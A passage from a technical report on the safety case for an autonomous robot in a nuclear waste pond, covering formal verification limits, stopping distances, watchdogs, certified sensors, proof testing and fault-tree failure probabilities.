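- When a velocity command arrives, the output is zero if the flag is set; otherwise it is the original command.

These proofs cover the Dafny model, not the Python code that runs on the robot, and the two may differ. Benjumea and colleagues say normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model the flag stays set until a message clears it. The model also sends a zero velocity only in response to the next navigation command. If the navigation package froze after commanding the robot to move forwards, the model would have no command to replace, and stopping would depend on the motor controller detecting that commands were no longer arriving.

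In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It came too close to obstacles so often that Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation settings, and the safety program still had to intervene several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they set out cones and barrels, moving some from their mapped positions before the run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. They do not give the number of trials, so readers cannot derive a pfd from the tests. By the formula for failure-free tests, 29 independent stops would have supported a pfd of 0.1.

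Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the processing of lidar data, the ROS messaging or the operating system. Their proofs do not account for perception errors, message delays or imprecise motors. The safety program and the navigation package share a computer and a lidar, although the architecture would allow separate ones. Benjumea and colleagues also do not claim that the whole robot is safe, since it might stop beside something hazardous.

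Safe-ROS also concedes that a hardware cut-off could do the same job, but favours a program so that later versions can do more, such as drive the robot back to a door. The pond robot's decision program also has to steer, and Safe-ROS has not yet verified a steering manoeuvre.

### From English requirements to the robot's processor

Autonomy and Verification's *Symbolic AI* describes a longer chain of evidence for a pond robot. The chain begins with requirements in structured English, which engineers translate by hand into a Gwendolen program and, separately, into the properties that AJPF will check. Coding standards limit the program and the properties to safe subsets of their languages, and reviewers check that engineers follow the standards.

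The engineers compile the program into Java bytecode and run it inside Java PathFinder on the robot's processor. They analyse every error and warning, make corrections and repeat the verification. Finally, they test the program on the robot's hardware with equipment that simulates its inputs. Anderson concludes that the result is a mathematical proof "end-to-end (requirements to target code)".

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Error that could remain |
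| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard to English requirement | Review | The requirement allows too little distance for a turn |
| English to program | Hand translation, review, model checking | The program has a fault that no property covers |
| English to property | Hand translation, review | The formula is weaker than the English |
| Program to property | Exhaustive search by AJPF | AJPF itself has a fault |
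| Checked program to working robot | Qualified virtual machine and operating system, tests on the hardware | A fault or delay appears only in normal operation |

Only the fourth link is a proof. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, makes the same point about formal verification in general. He says that it establishes that one formal model is consistent with another. The rest of the safety case has to show that those models match the real program and requirement, that the verified version is the one in use, and that the tools are sound.

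Running Java PathFinder on the robot's processor removes only some of the differences between verification and service. During the search, Java PathFinder's own virtual machine executes the program, but in service the robot's virtual machine executes it directly. A fault in the robot's virtual machine may therefore appear only in service.

The two hand translations offer some protection, because if only one engineer misreads the English, the program and the property will disagree and AJPF will report a violation. But AJPF cannot detect an error in the English itself. Suppose the requirement is for the robot to turn when a wall is within one metre, but the robot needs 1.5 metres to avoid it. Both translations will use one metre, so AJPF will report no violation and the robot will hit the wall.

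Rushby gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of this kind of failure. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally required two conditions for MCAS to activate, then removed one, so a single sensor could trigger it. In both fatal crashes, a faulty sensor apparently triggered it soon after take-off. As far as Rushby knows, the software behaved as its requirements specified.

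*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the checked formulas back into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with what they intended. A pond operator could then read "the robot turns when a wall is within one metre". To judge whether one metre is enough, someone would still have to know how far the robot travels during a turn.

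### Tools that do not exist yet

Anderson and Dennis acknowledged that Gwendolen relies on academic, Java-based software, and this reliance weakens the chain. The example simply assumes that a real-time Java virtual machine has been qualified to SIL 3 with the VxWorks operating system, and it leaves the hardware's name blank. The only detail in the note beside this assumption is that researchers at York have done some work on such a machine.

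SIL 3 would also be barely enough. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is at the strictest end of the SIL 3 band. ONR initially expects SIL 4 techniques to be used to support a claim at that level.

Fourteen arguments in the case, including the one about formal verification, cite Autonomy and Verification's *Design Justification Report (DJR)* as evidence. That report is an empty placeholder, so a developer would still have to produce the "end-to-end proof".

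Instead of using Java, a developer could write the decision rules in a language with established industrial tools and prove properties of that code. Benjumea and colleagues mention SPARK, a version of the Ada language for safety-critical programs, as a language designed for proof. Such proofs have required specialists, who are scarce, but AI may reduce that need. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), Amazon's Byron Cook discussed using mathematical proof to check AI output. According to sysdesign-wiki's 2026 summary of the interview, Cook finds that language models have made proof tools such as Lean and Isabelle much easier to use.

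This kind of help suits safety work because the proof checker rejects any faulty proof the language model writes, so the developer does not have to trust the model. But Cook's team has so far proved the correctness of cloud software, such as Amazon's authorisation engine and its cryptographic code, which does not have to avoid physical obstacles. On a robot, proofs that took less effort would make it more practical to replace the academic tools. However, even a perfect proof of the one-metre rule would not correct the rule itself, which leaves the robot half a metre short of the distance it needs.

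### A correct decision can come too late

A formula that contains "eventually" holds even if the robot turns a minute after detecting the wall. Gwendolen itself has little notion of duration, since the program requests an action and separate Java code carries it out. At 0.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 10 cm, twice the limit in Safe-ROS, before the robot even begins to slow down. The full distance is:

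stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while slowing down | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 m/s | 2 cm | 0.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 0.2 m/s | 4 cm | 2 cm | 6 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 cm | 12.5 cm | 22.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 20 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |

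On these figures, a robot travelling faster than about 0.17 metres per second could follow the five-centimetre rule exactly and still hit the obstacle. A better rule would make the limit depend on speed. The pond robot needs even more room, because it floats and has no brakes.

Several small delays can add up to 0.2 seconds. In Safe-ROS, the lidar has to complete a scan, ROS has to send a message to the Java program, the program has to run its plan, and the stop signal has to travel back. An ordinary Java virtual machine can also pause a program unpredictably to reclaim memory, which is one reason to want a real-time version.

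Some model checkers, such as UPPAAL, can handle deadlines. But UPPAAL checks a separate model of the program, so someone has to show that the model matches the code. Benjumea and colleagues suggest extracting a timed model from the agent's code, as earlier researchers did for platoons of vehicles, but leave this for future work. A developer can also measure response times on the target hardware, but the longest delay in a million measurements may not be the longest possible.

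### Monitors and watchdog timers

Because of this uncertainty, the pond robot also needs its watchdog timers and runtime monitors. A watchdog timer counts down and cuts power to the motors unless the program keeps resetting it. Autonomy and Verification's *Watch Dog Timers (WDT)* provides separate timers for the collision sensor, the decision component, the conventional controller and the runtime monitors.

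The main program should reset the watchdog only after completing a full decision cycle. A timer interrupt, which is a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals, should not reset it, because the interrupt can keep running after the main program has frozen. Even with this design, a watchdog that waits half a second before cutting the power lets a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travel 25 cm in that time. The watchdog also cannot detect a program that completes every cycle on time but chooses the wrong action.

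The operational monitor has to enforce the time limit, which AJPF cannot express. Autonomy and Verification's *Operational Monitor* gives the example of a robot that moves or accelerates too fast for its distance from an obstacle. The monitor could use the stopping formula, with measured coasting distances in place of the braking term. If a robot needed 22.5 cm to stop, the monitor would cut the power when the wall was within 22.5 cm plus a margin. This takes a few lines of conventional code and enforces the limit, provided that the sensor reports the distance correctly and the developer allows for the monitor's own delay.

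Other monitors check whether the inputs are believable. Autonomy and Verification's *Health Monitor* looks for surroundings that appear to change impossibly fast, or for a temperature that disagrees with a second thermometer. The paper's *Environmental monitor* covers conditions such as heat and electromagnetic noise. The paper also lists whether obstacles absorb sonar or are too small to detect as directly measurable. This is optimistic, because the robot would receive no echo from such obstacles. The operator would have to find them by surveying the pond in some other way.

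Monitors can also expose faulty requirements before the robot enters service. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) summarises a project on a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Experiments on real hardware also showed that requirements which seemed satisfactory in simulation could run into physical limits.

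### From a proof to a failure probability

AJPF either finds a run that violates the property or reports that there is none, so it does not give a failure rate. If the inputs are right and everything else the result depends on is sound, the program never violates the property. If any of these conditions fails, the proof does not show how often the program will fail. Anderson's figure of 10⁻⁴ must therefore reflect doubt about the requirements, the translations, the tools and the hardware. Anderson calls it a "process based claim" and does not derive it.

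In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) offer a way to make such doubt explicit. They call software *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure. The *probability of imperfection* is the assessor's degree of belief that the software would fail on at least one demand. The program with the one-metre rule is imperfect even though it is correct, because correctness is relative to a specification.

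Littlewood and Rushby introduced this measure to combine a simple system with a more complex one, but it also gives a limit for a single program. A perfect program never fails, so only the imperfect case contributes to the pfd:

pfd = P(imperfect) × P(fails on a demand, if imperfect)

The second factor cannot exceed 1. The software's pfd therefore cannot exceed its probability of imperfection.

Suppose an assessor assigns a 1% chance that the requirement is wrong, a 0.5% chance that the formula fails to capture it, and a 0.5% chance that the tools or the virtual machine conceal a fault. The probability of imperfection is then at most 2%, and so is the pfd. To reach 10⁻⁴ this way, the assessor would have to expect only one in 10,000 programs developed like this one to contain a dangerous fault. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using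 the operating record of earlier, similar systems to support such a belief. Academic software that has never been used in safety equipment has no comparable record.

The limit is pessimistic because it allows for an imperfect program that fails on every demand, and testing would soon expose such a program. Rushby describes a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that uses this fact. They showed how to assume the least favourable failure rate for an imperfect program, so the assessor does not have to guess it. If the assessor is 90% confident that the program has no faults, and the program then handles a number of demands without failing, the assessor can be reasonably confident that it will handle ten times as many more.

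The same reasoning shows how many tests a claim of 10⁻⁴ needs. Let π be the probability of imperfection before testing and *q* the pfd that the program would have if it were imperfect. After *m* demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives:

pfd = π*q*(1 − *q*)ᵐ ÷ [1 − π + π(1 − *q*)ᵐ]

The worst value of *q* is close to 1 ÷ *m*, because the tests would probably have revealed a failure if *q* were large, and the program hardly ever fails if *q* is tiny. Using this value gives the following numbers.

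| Probability of imperfection before testing | Failure-free demands needed for a pfd of 10⁻⁴ |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | about 2,800 |
| 10% | about 390 |
| 1% | about 37 |

Without any prior confidence in the program, the developer would need the 29,956 failure-free tests calculated earlier for the same pfd at 95% confidence. The two approaches are not quite equivalent, because the table gives the assessor's probability of failure on the next demand, not a 95% confidence limit. Still, a proof that justifies only 90% confidence is useful if the developer adds a few hundred good tests. Anderson's figure is per year, so at two demands a year it corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, and the numbers in the table would double.

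Those tests are practical for the decision component because engineers can feed it recorded or simulated sensor readings without waiting for the robot to approach a wall. The readings have to represent the situations the robot will meet, and the program has to run on the target hardware so that the tests include its delays. The testers must also judge each result by whether the robot would have hit something, because the one-metre rule will pass every test judged by the English requirement.

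The assessor must choose the probability of imperfection before seeing the results, and a single failure invalidates the argument. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a fault destroys the claim of perfection and that the developer must then replace the whole channel. This is stricter than the pond robot's procedure of correcting errors and verifying again. A developer can reasonably correct faults while writing the program, but an assessor who finds one in the finished version has reason to doubt the process that missed it.

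Littlewood and Rushby's calculation leaves out hardware failures, so these have to be added. If the processor failed dangerously 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a year of continuous operation would produce an expected 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures, almost nine times Anderson's figure for the whole component. If the watchdogs and monitors detected 90% of these failures and cut the power in time, the remaining 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ would still use up most of the allowance. Anderson's figure includes the monitors, so the developer would have to introduce faults deliberately and measure how many the monitors detect.

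## Evidence for the collision sensor, controller and motors

A verified decision component can prevent a collision only if the sensor detects the wall and the motors turn the robot away. The safety case relies entirely on the collision sensor for detection, and the sensor's claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴ is another process-based figure, according to Autonomy and Verification. At two demands a year, that pfd would mean an average of one missed detection every 5,000 years.

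The sensor can miss an obstacle for three reasons, and all of them count towards the same 10⁻⁴:

sensor pfd ≈ P(hardware has failed) + P(software fault prevents detection) + P(sensor works but cannot detect this obstacle)

### Hardware faults and proof tests

A proof test is a periodic check for faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose hidden dangerous faults occur at a constant rate λ, and a technician tests the sensor every *T* hours and repairs any fault at once. The probability that the sensor has failed *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when it is small. It rises steadily from zero to λ*T*, so its average is half of that:

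pfd ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2

The table shows the highest λ that meets the target, first if hardware faults account for the whole 10⁻⁴ and then if they account for a third of it.

| Test interval | Hidden dangerous faults per hour, whole allowance | Hidden dangerous faults per hour, a third of the allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Monthly | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Weekly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

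*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, restricts the formula to functions with at most one demand a year and requires the demand rate multiplied by the test interval to be well below 1. With four demands a year for both hazards, the product is 4 for yearly tests, 0.33 for monthly tests and 0.08 for weekly tests. When demands are frequent, the accident frequency cannot exceed λ, as in the earlier relay example. A λ of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour gives at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, the same as a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at two demands a year.

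Most modern sensors also run diagnostics, which check for faults during operation and signal the machine to stop when they find one. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) lists 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours for the ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor made by Sonair. The diagnostics detect 2,801 of these, leaving 150, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. With yearly proof tests, the formula gives a pfd of 1.3 × 10⁻² without the diagnostics and 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ with them. Monthly tests would reduce the second figure to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. ONR allows only limited credit for diagnostic software and rejects any claim that it detects 100% of faults.

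Proof tests miss faults too. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that they find everything "overly optimistic for many applications". A technician who holds a panel in front of the pond robot's sensor would discover a dead transducer (the part that sends and receives sound), but not one that has become too weak to detect a thin pipe. If a test finds a fraction *c* of the hidden faults, and the rest remain until someone replaces the sensor after *L* hours, the pfd becomes:

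pfd ≈ *c*λ*T* ÷ 2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L* ÷ 2

A sensor with the ADAR's failure rate has a pfd of 7 × 10⁻⁴ if monthly tests find 90% of its hidden faults and the operator replaces it after ten years. Nearly all of this pfd comes from the faults that the tests miss, so testing more often would hardly help. Reaching 10⁻⁴ would require monthly tests that find more than 99% of hidden faults, or much earlier replacement.

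HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry* lists common reasons for poor proof-test coverage, including that some parts cannot be tested without destroying them and some test methods do not detect faults in a backup channel.

The robot's normal work can provide extra tests of the collision sensor. On each of its 200 approaches to a wall a year, the robot can log whether the sensor detected the wall, even when the classifier has already started a turn. A sensor that misses a known wall has probably failed. This check would happen every 44 hours on average and need no technician, but it would reveal only faults that affect the detection of ordinary walls.

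### What certified sensors offer

The ADAR is certified for SIL 2, and under its certificate it must not be used in a safety function with a higher level. It is also certified to performance level d (PL d), a grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849 that roughly corresponds to SIL 2. Rockwell Automation lists a laser scanner with PL d and 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. Pepperl+Fuchs' product manual *Ultrasonic Sensor System USi®-safety* also gives PL d. Some of the company's other ultrasonic sensors reach only SIL 1 individually, and Pepperl+Fuchs requires two channels for SIL 2.

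A pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC 61508 puts it in SIL 3, but ONR expects SIL 4. ONR's example of how to justify off-the-shelf smart devices (instruments with built-in software that the user cannot reprogram) stops at SIL 3. Anderson's figure is 10 to 100 times better than the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² that ONR accepts for SIL 2 equipment such as the ADAR. At two demands a year, a sensor with a pfd of 10⁻³ would allow one accident in 500 years, which meets the target of one in ten years but not the target of one in 1,000 years.

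These products are also unsuitable for underwater use. Pepperl+Fuchs designed the USi-safety only for air, and SICK lists underwater and outdoor use as inappropriate for its nanoScan3 Pro safety laser scanner. Both companies also exclude explosive atmospheres, which matters in a pond where hydrogen can collect at the surface. There appears to be no underwater obstacle sensor with a published safety certificate, although sonar for detecting obstacles under water exists. For example, Sonardyne's *Obstacle avoidance* describes a forward-looking sonar for ships with a range of 1,500 metres.

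The pond robot floats, so its designer could mount a certified sensor above the waterline. In an indoor pond without an explosive atmosphere, this sensor could detect walls that rise out of the water, but not a pipe or container just below the surface. A scanner like the nanoScan3 also misses obstacles above or below the single plane it scans.

### Faults in the sensor's software

Proof tests are designed to find broken parts, not software faults. To prevent software faults, IEC 61508 requires developers to write and review requirements, follow coding rules, test each module and the complete device, and control every change. Higher SILs call for more of the standard's recommended techniques and more independent assessment.

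*Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, by Guerra, Butler and George, describes how assessors evaluated a temperature transmitter in a pilot study for a proposed UK reactor. The manufacturer answered a questionnaire of about 400 questions, derived from IEC 61508 and set to SIL 3. The assessors then spent three days at the manufacturer's premises reviewing the evidence. They found a limited number of gaps, all of which the manufacturer could feasibly close.

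The independent checks used different tools from the manufacturer's. Guerra and colleagues used static analysis to look for run-time errors, data that two routines might corrupt by using it at the same time, and ways the program could run out of working memory. They also proved that one fairly complex function matched its mathematical specification, tested the device's accuracy and response time, and checked that its communication features could not disturb the measurement. A similar check on the pond robot's sensor could show that sending mapping data never delays an obstacle signal. The pilot did only enough of each analysis to show that it was feasible, so it did not establish a failure rate.

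Static analysis requires the source code. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain it, but manufacturers treat it as valuable property and sell few sensors to nuclear sites.

For statistical tests, engineers can replay recorded echoes to the sensor's software, choosing them at random in the proportions expected in the pond. The failure-free test formula requires about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, which would take just over five days at ten seconds each. ONR also requires every test to start with the system in the same state. These tests check how the software interprets an echo, but not whether a real obstacle would produce one.

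A certificate does not replace these checks. Guerra and Hinde, in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, report significant weaknesses in the development of a system already certified to SIL 3. They work for Adelard, which carries out such assessments and so has an interest in the matter, but they also give a general reason for caution. Under standard assumptions, software with *N* remaining faults that has operated for time *T* has this lower limit on its average time between failures:

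average time between failures ≥ e*T* ÷ *N*

Here e is about 2.72. With five remaining faults and ten years of operation, the formula guarantees only 5.4 years between failures. A guarantee of 10,000 years would require about 18,000 years of operation, which 1,800 sensors could accumulate in ten years if they all worked in similar conditions. The actual reliability may be much better than the guaranteed figure. Longer programs tend to contain more faults, but Guerra and Hinde point out that certification generally ignores program size.

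### Obstacles that a working sensor misses

A sensor with no faults at all can still miss an obstacle because of how sound or light behaves.

| Limit | What happens | Possible example in the pond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle | A smooth surface reflects the sound away from the sensor | A steel panel at 45 degrees to the robot |
| Shape | A thin or pointed object returns too little sound | A hanging cable |
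| Material | A soft surface absorbs the sound | Foam insulation on a pipe |
| Turbid water | Sediment scatters and absorbs laser light | Sludge stirred up by the propellers |
| Dead zone | The transducer is still vibrating from its own pulse when the echo returns | A plastic sheet caught on the front of the robot |

The ADAR's certificate covers objects "larger than the device's detection capability". A sensor that misses a smaller cable is still working as certified, so the miss does not count towards the 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. Guerra and Hinde add that a certificate may rest on unstated assumptions about the surroundings and about which state is safe.

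The developer therefore has to test the sensor with the pond's own obstacles. Pepperl+Fuchs recommends using the smallest relevant test object, preferably one that reflects sound poorly, and approaching it at the highest expected speed. The test should also include the lowest expected temperature. Sound travels more slowly in colder air or water, so the echo returns later and the obstacle seems further away than it is.

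Six types of obstacle, five angles, three levels of cloudiness and two temperatures give 180 combinations. Testing each one ten times would take 1,800 runs. If the sensor misses a particular obstacle half the time, ten runs will almost certainly include a miss. If it misses the obstacle 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that all ten runs will succeed, so the developer should do more runs wherever the echo is weak.

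The developer then has to multiply each miss rate by the share of demands that involve that obstacle. If one demand in 1,000 involves a hanging cable and the sonar misses half of them, cables alone contribute 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the pfd, five times the whole allowance. Such obstacles may be more common among demands than in the pond, because the classifier may miss them too.

A motorised carriage in a test tank could move the sensor towards an obstacle once a minute. At that rate, the 30,000 runs needed for 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence would take three weeks. Choosing a realistic mixture of obstacles is much harder, because nobody knows what the robot will meet on one demand in 10,000. 10⁻⁴ is therefore difficult to defend in a pond full of old equipment. It would be more plausible if the operator first removed loose cables and debris, or kept the robot in an area already surveyed.

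### The controller and motors

Anderson gives no separate figure for the controller and motors, but the function's total leaves 10⁻⁴ for them. The controller's software needs the same kinds of evidence as the sensor's. For the hardware, engineers list the ways each part can fail, deliberately introduce those faults, and measure how long the robot takes to reach a safe state.

| Fault | What the robot does | Protection |
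| --- | --- | --- |
| One motor fails to reverse | Turns too slowly to avoid the wall | A timer cuts the power |
| The controller freezes | Repeats its last command | A watchdog cuts the power |
| A motor drive stays on | Drives on or spins | A relay upstream cuts the power |
| A relay's contacts weld together | Keeps its power when it should stop | A second relay in series |

In *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, Anderson's claim that the motors need no backup depends on cutting their power. But Method 2 normally uses the motors to steer away, so a motor that fails to reverse is dangerous until something, such as the optional timer, cuts the power.

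The relay should need a current to hold its contacts closed, so that a broken control wire cuts the power. A surge from a jammed propeller can still weld the contacts together. If this happened on average once in a million hours, the pfd would be 4.4 × 10⁻³ with yearly tests and 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ with weekly tests. The robot could run the test itself before each survey by opening the relay and checking that the motors lose power. With two relays in series, it must open them one at a time, because opening both together would cut the power even if one had welded, and the test would miss the fault.

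### Coasting after the power is cut

Once the propellers stop, only the water slows the robot. If drag is proportional to the square of its speed, a robot that starts at speed *v*₀ has this speed after coasting a distance *x*:

*v* = *v*₀ × e^(−*kx* ÷ *m*)

Here *m* is the robot's mass, including the water that moves with it, and *k* measures the drag. The table assumes that the robot starts at 0.5 metres per second and that *m* ÷ *k* is 1.5 metres.

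| Distance coasted | Speed | Share of impact energy remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 0.36 m/s | 51% |
| 1.5 m | 0.18 m/s | 14% |
| 3 m | 0.07 m/s | 2% |

In this model the speed never reaches zero, so the developer should work out how far the robot travels before it is slow enough for an impact to be harmless. If that speed is 0.1 metres per second, the distance is 2.4 metres. A sensor that detects the wall at 2 metres would detect it too late, even with no delay in cutting the power. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that sensor would detect the wall in time only if the robot was travelling no faster than about 0.36 metres per second.

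The developer should measure the real coasting distance with the heaviest load, at the highest speed, and with any current from the pond's pumps pushing the robot towards the wall. In this model, the distance is proportional to mass, so new equipment that makes the robot 20% heavier without adding drag makes it coast 20% further.

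## Calculating the failure probability of the whole function

The developer must combine the figures for the collision sensor, the decision component, and the controller and motors into one figure for the function. Anderson does this in a few lines of the main argument in Autonomy and Verification. The stated total does not match the terms listed, and the calculation mixes failures per demand with failures per year. Depending on how an analyst corrects the calculation, the robot has an accident about once in 800 years or at most once in 3,300 years.

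### Anderson's calculation, line by line

| Line | Stated figure | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected failures of the robot | Under 2 pdfy for each of two hazards, 4 in total | The page does not define "pdfy" |
| Collision sensor | 10⁻⁴ pfd | Per demand |
| Decision component with its monitors | 10⁻⁴ pdfy | Apparently per year |
| Whole function | 3 × 10⁻⁴ pdfy | The two terms above add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
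| Remaining accidents | 1.2 × 10⁻³ pdfy | Multiplies a yearly figure by demands per year |

As explained earlier, "pdfy" makes most sense as dangerous failures per year. The page also calls the sensor's figure a "safe failure rate", but the calculation works only if it is the rate of dangerous failures.

The missing 10⁻⁴ probably belongs to the controller and motors. *Autonomy and Verification* lists four elements of the avoidance function: the classifier, the collision sensor, the decision component and the motor control. The classifier has no claim, so a claim of 10⁻⁴ for each of the other three would give the stated total. The missing figure could instead belong to the runtime monitors, because *Runtime Monitors and a WDT are implemented* mentions a claim for the monitors and the watchdog without giving a number. But Anderson's figure for the decision component already includes the monitors,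 and a failed monitor does not cause an accident unless something else fails too. Anderson may also have rounded up, since the page describes the total as conservative.

The last line is correct if 3 × 10⁻⁴ is a pfd, and four demands a year then give 1.2 × 10⁻³ accidents a year. If 3 × 10⁻⁴ is a yearly frequency, it equals about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, and multiplying it by the demand rate is a mistake. As with the relay in the earlier example, accidents cannot outnumber dangerous failures, so there are at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year.

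| How to read the three claims of 10⁻⁴ | Calculation | Accidents a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All per demand | 4 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| All per year | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | At most 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sensor per demand, the other two per year | 4 × 10⁻⁴ + 2 × 10⁻⁴ | At most 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sensor and motors per demand, decision component per year | 8 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ | At most 9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The third row is closest to the printed units. Only the first row exceeds the stricter target of one accident in 1,000 years, and collision and splashing would each meet that target if the operator could justify counting them separately. The choice of units therefore matters little at a dose below 2 mSv. At 10 mSv, the design would fail whichever units were used, because all four rows exceed the limit of 10⁻⁴ accidents a year given in Anderson's slides.

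The same page has a simpler calculation for Method 1. It multiplies the whisker guard's pfd of 10⁻⁴ by four demands a year to give 4 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The units are consistent here. The published totals make the guard look three times safer than Method 2, but it would be only 1.5 times safer if the third row is right.

These totals exclude accidents that the function itself causes. The unnecessary turns in the earlier example caused 0.036 accidents a year, 30 times Anderson's total. Littlewood and Rushby give such failures a separate term in their risk formula because making demands rarer does not reduce them.

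### The function as a fault tree

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough. At an AND gate, all of them have to happen. For Method 2, a simplified tree looks like this:

```
Robot fails to avoid the obstacle
└─ OR
   ├─ Nothing detects the obstacle
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Collision sensor misses it (10⁻⁴)
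   │     └─ Classifier misses it (taken as certain)
   ├─ No correct decision in time (10⁻⁴ for the pair)
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Decision program fails
   │     └─ Monitors and watchdog fail to cut the power
   ├─ Controller or motors fail to turn the robot (10⁻⁴)
   └─ Electronics lose power while the motors keep running (no figure)
```

The three branches with figures form a series, in which every part has to work. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is:

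1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³ = 2.9997 × 10⁻⁴

Adding the three figures gives 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost the same. The sum is still a safe upper limit if the failures are related, because failures that happen together are counted more than once. An analyst can therefore add the figures for parts in series without knowing how the parts depend on each other. At an AND gate, however, multiplying the figures gives too low an answer if the failures tend to coincide.

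The calculation can also go wrong when the same failure affects two components. *The SIS, of which the SIF is part, is adequately safe* notes that the runtime monitors take their input from the same sensors as the decision component. Suppose the sonar overstates the distance to the wall on one demand in 10,000, causing both to fail. Apart from this error, the decision component fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitors miss one bad decision in 100. Multiplying the total failure probabilities of the two components gives 1.1 × 10⁻³ × 1.01 × 10⁻², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But the sonar error alone causes a failure on 10⁻⁴ of demands, so the correct figure is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times higher.

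To avoid this mistake, analysts reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. This tree has two. One contains only the sonar error, which is therefore a single point of failure, and the other contains both a program failure and a monitor failure.

Fault trees were designed for parts that break, but a classifier can miss a wall even when it is working as built. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* therefore adds "deficiencies" to the tree. A deficiency combines a weakness with the condition that exposes it, such as a network that performs badly at low contrast and a pond full of sediment. Zeller tried this on a rover with ultrasonic sensors and a neural network that detects pedestrians. The tree helped engineers find combinations of events that nothing protected against, but Zeller did not yet have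 a method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies.

### When both sensors fail together

Anderson avoids the problem of dependence at the first AND gate by assuming that the classifier always misses. A developer who wanted credit for the classifier would need to know how often the classifier and the collision sensor miss the same obstacles.

Suppose every approach to an obstacle counts as a demand, and 99.9% of demands occur in clear water. The other 0.1% occur in turbid water, where the classifier is useless and the collision sensor, perhaps a lidar, performs poorly. Within each kind of water, the two devices miss obstacles independently of each other.

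| Water | Share of demands | Sensor misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 99.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Turbid | 0.1% | 9% | 100% | 9 × 10⁻² |
| All demands | 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 5.1% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the two average failure probabilities gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The true figure is 9 × 10⁻⁵, about 18 times higher, because almost all the joint failures happen in turbid water. Although the classifier detects 95% of obstacles overall, it reduces the probability of a detection failure by only a tenth, from 10⁻⁴. With these numbers, claiming no credit for the classifier barely raises the failure probability Anderson calculates.

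Littlewood and Rushby give the general result, from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ is the probability that a device fails on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance measures whether the two devices tend to fail on the same kinds of demand. In the example, the covariance is 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of the total. To calculate it, the developer has to know how each device performs in each condition, which can't be worked out from the two averages.

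The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the difficult 0.1% of demands involve hanging cables in clear water. A sonar misses 9% of them, but the classifier misses only 1%. The two devices then miss the same demand in about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of cases, less than a third of what multiplying the averages would give. This is a good reason to choose a second sensor whose weaknesses differ from the camera's, even if another sensor has a slightly lower average miss rate.

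Random testing would probably not reveal the turbid-water problem. Among 3,000 demands, only about three would be in turbid water, and there is a 76% chance that the two devices would never miss together. A hundred deliberate tests in turbid water would produce about nine joint failures, but the developer would still need to estimate separately how often the water is turbid.

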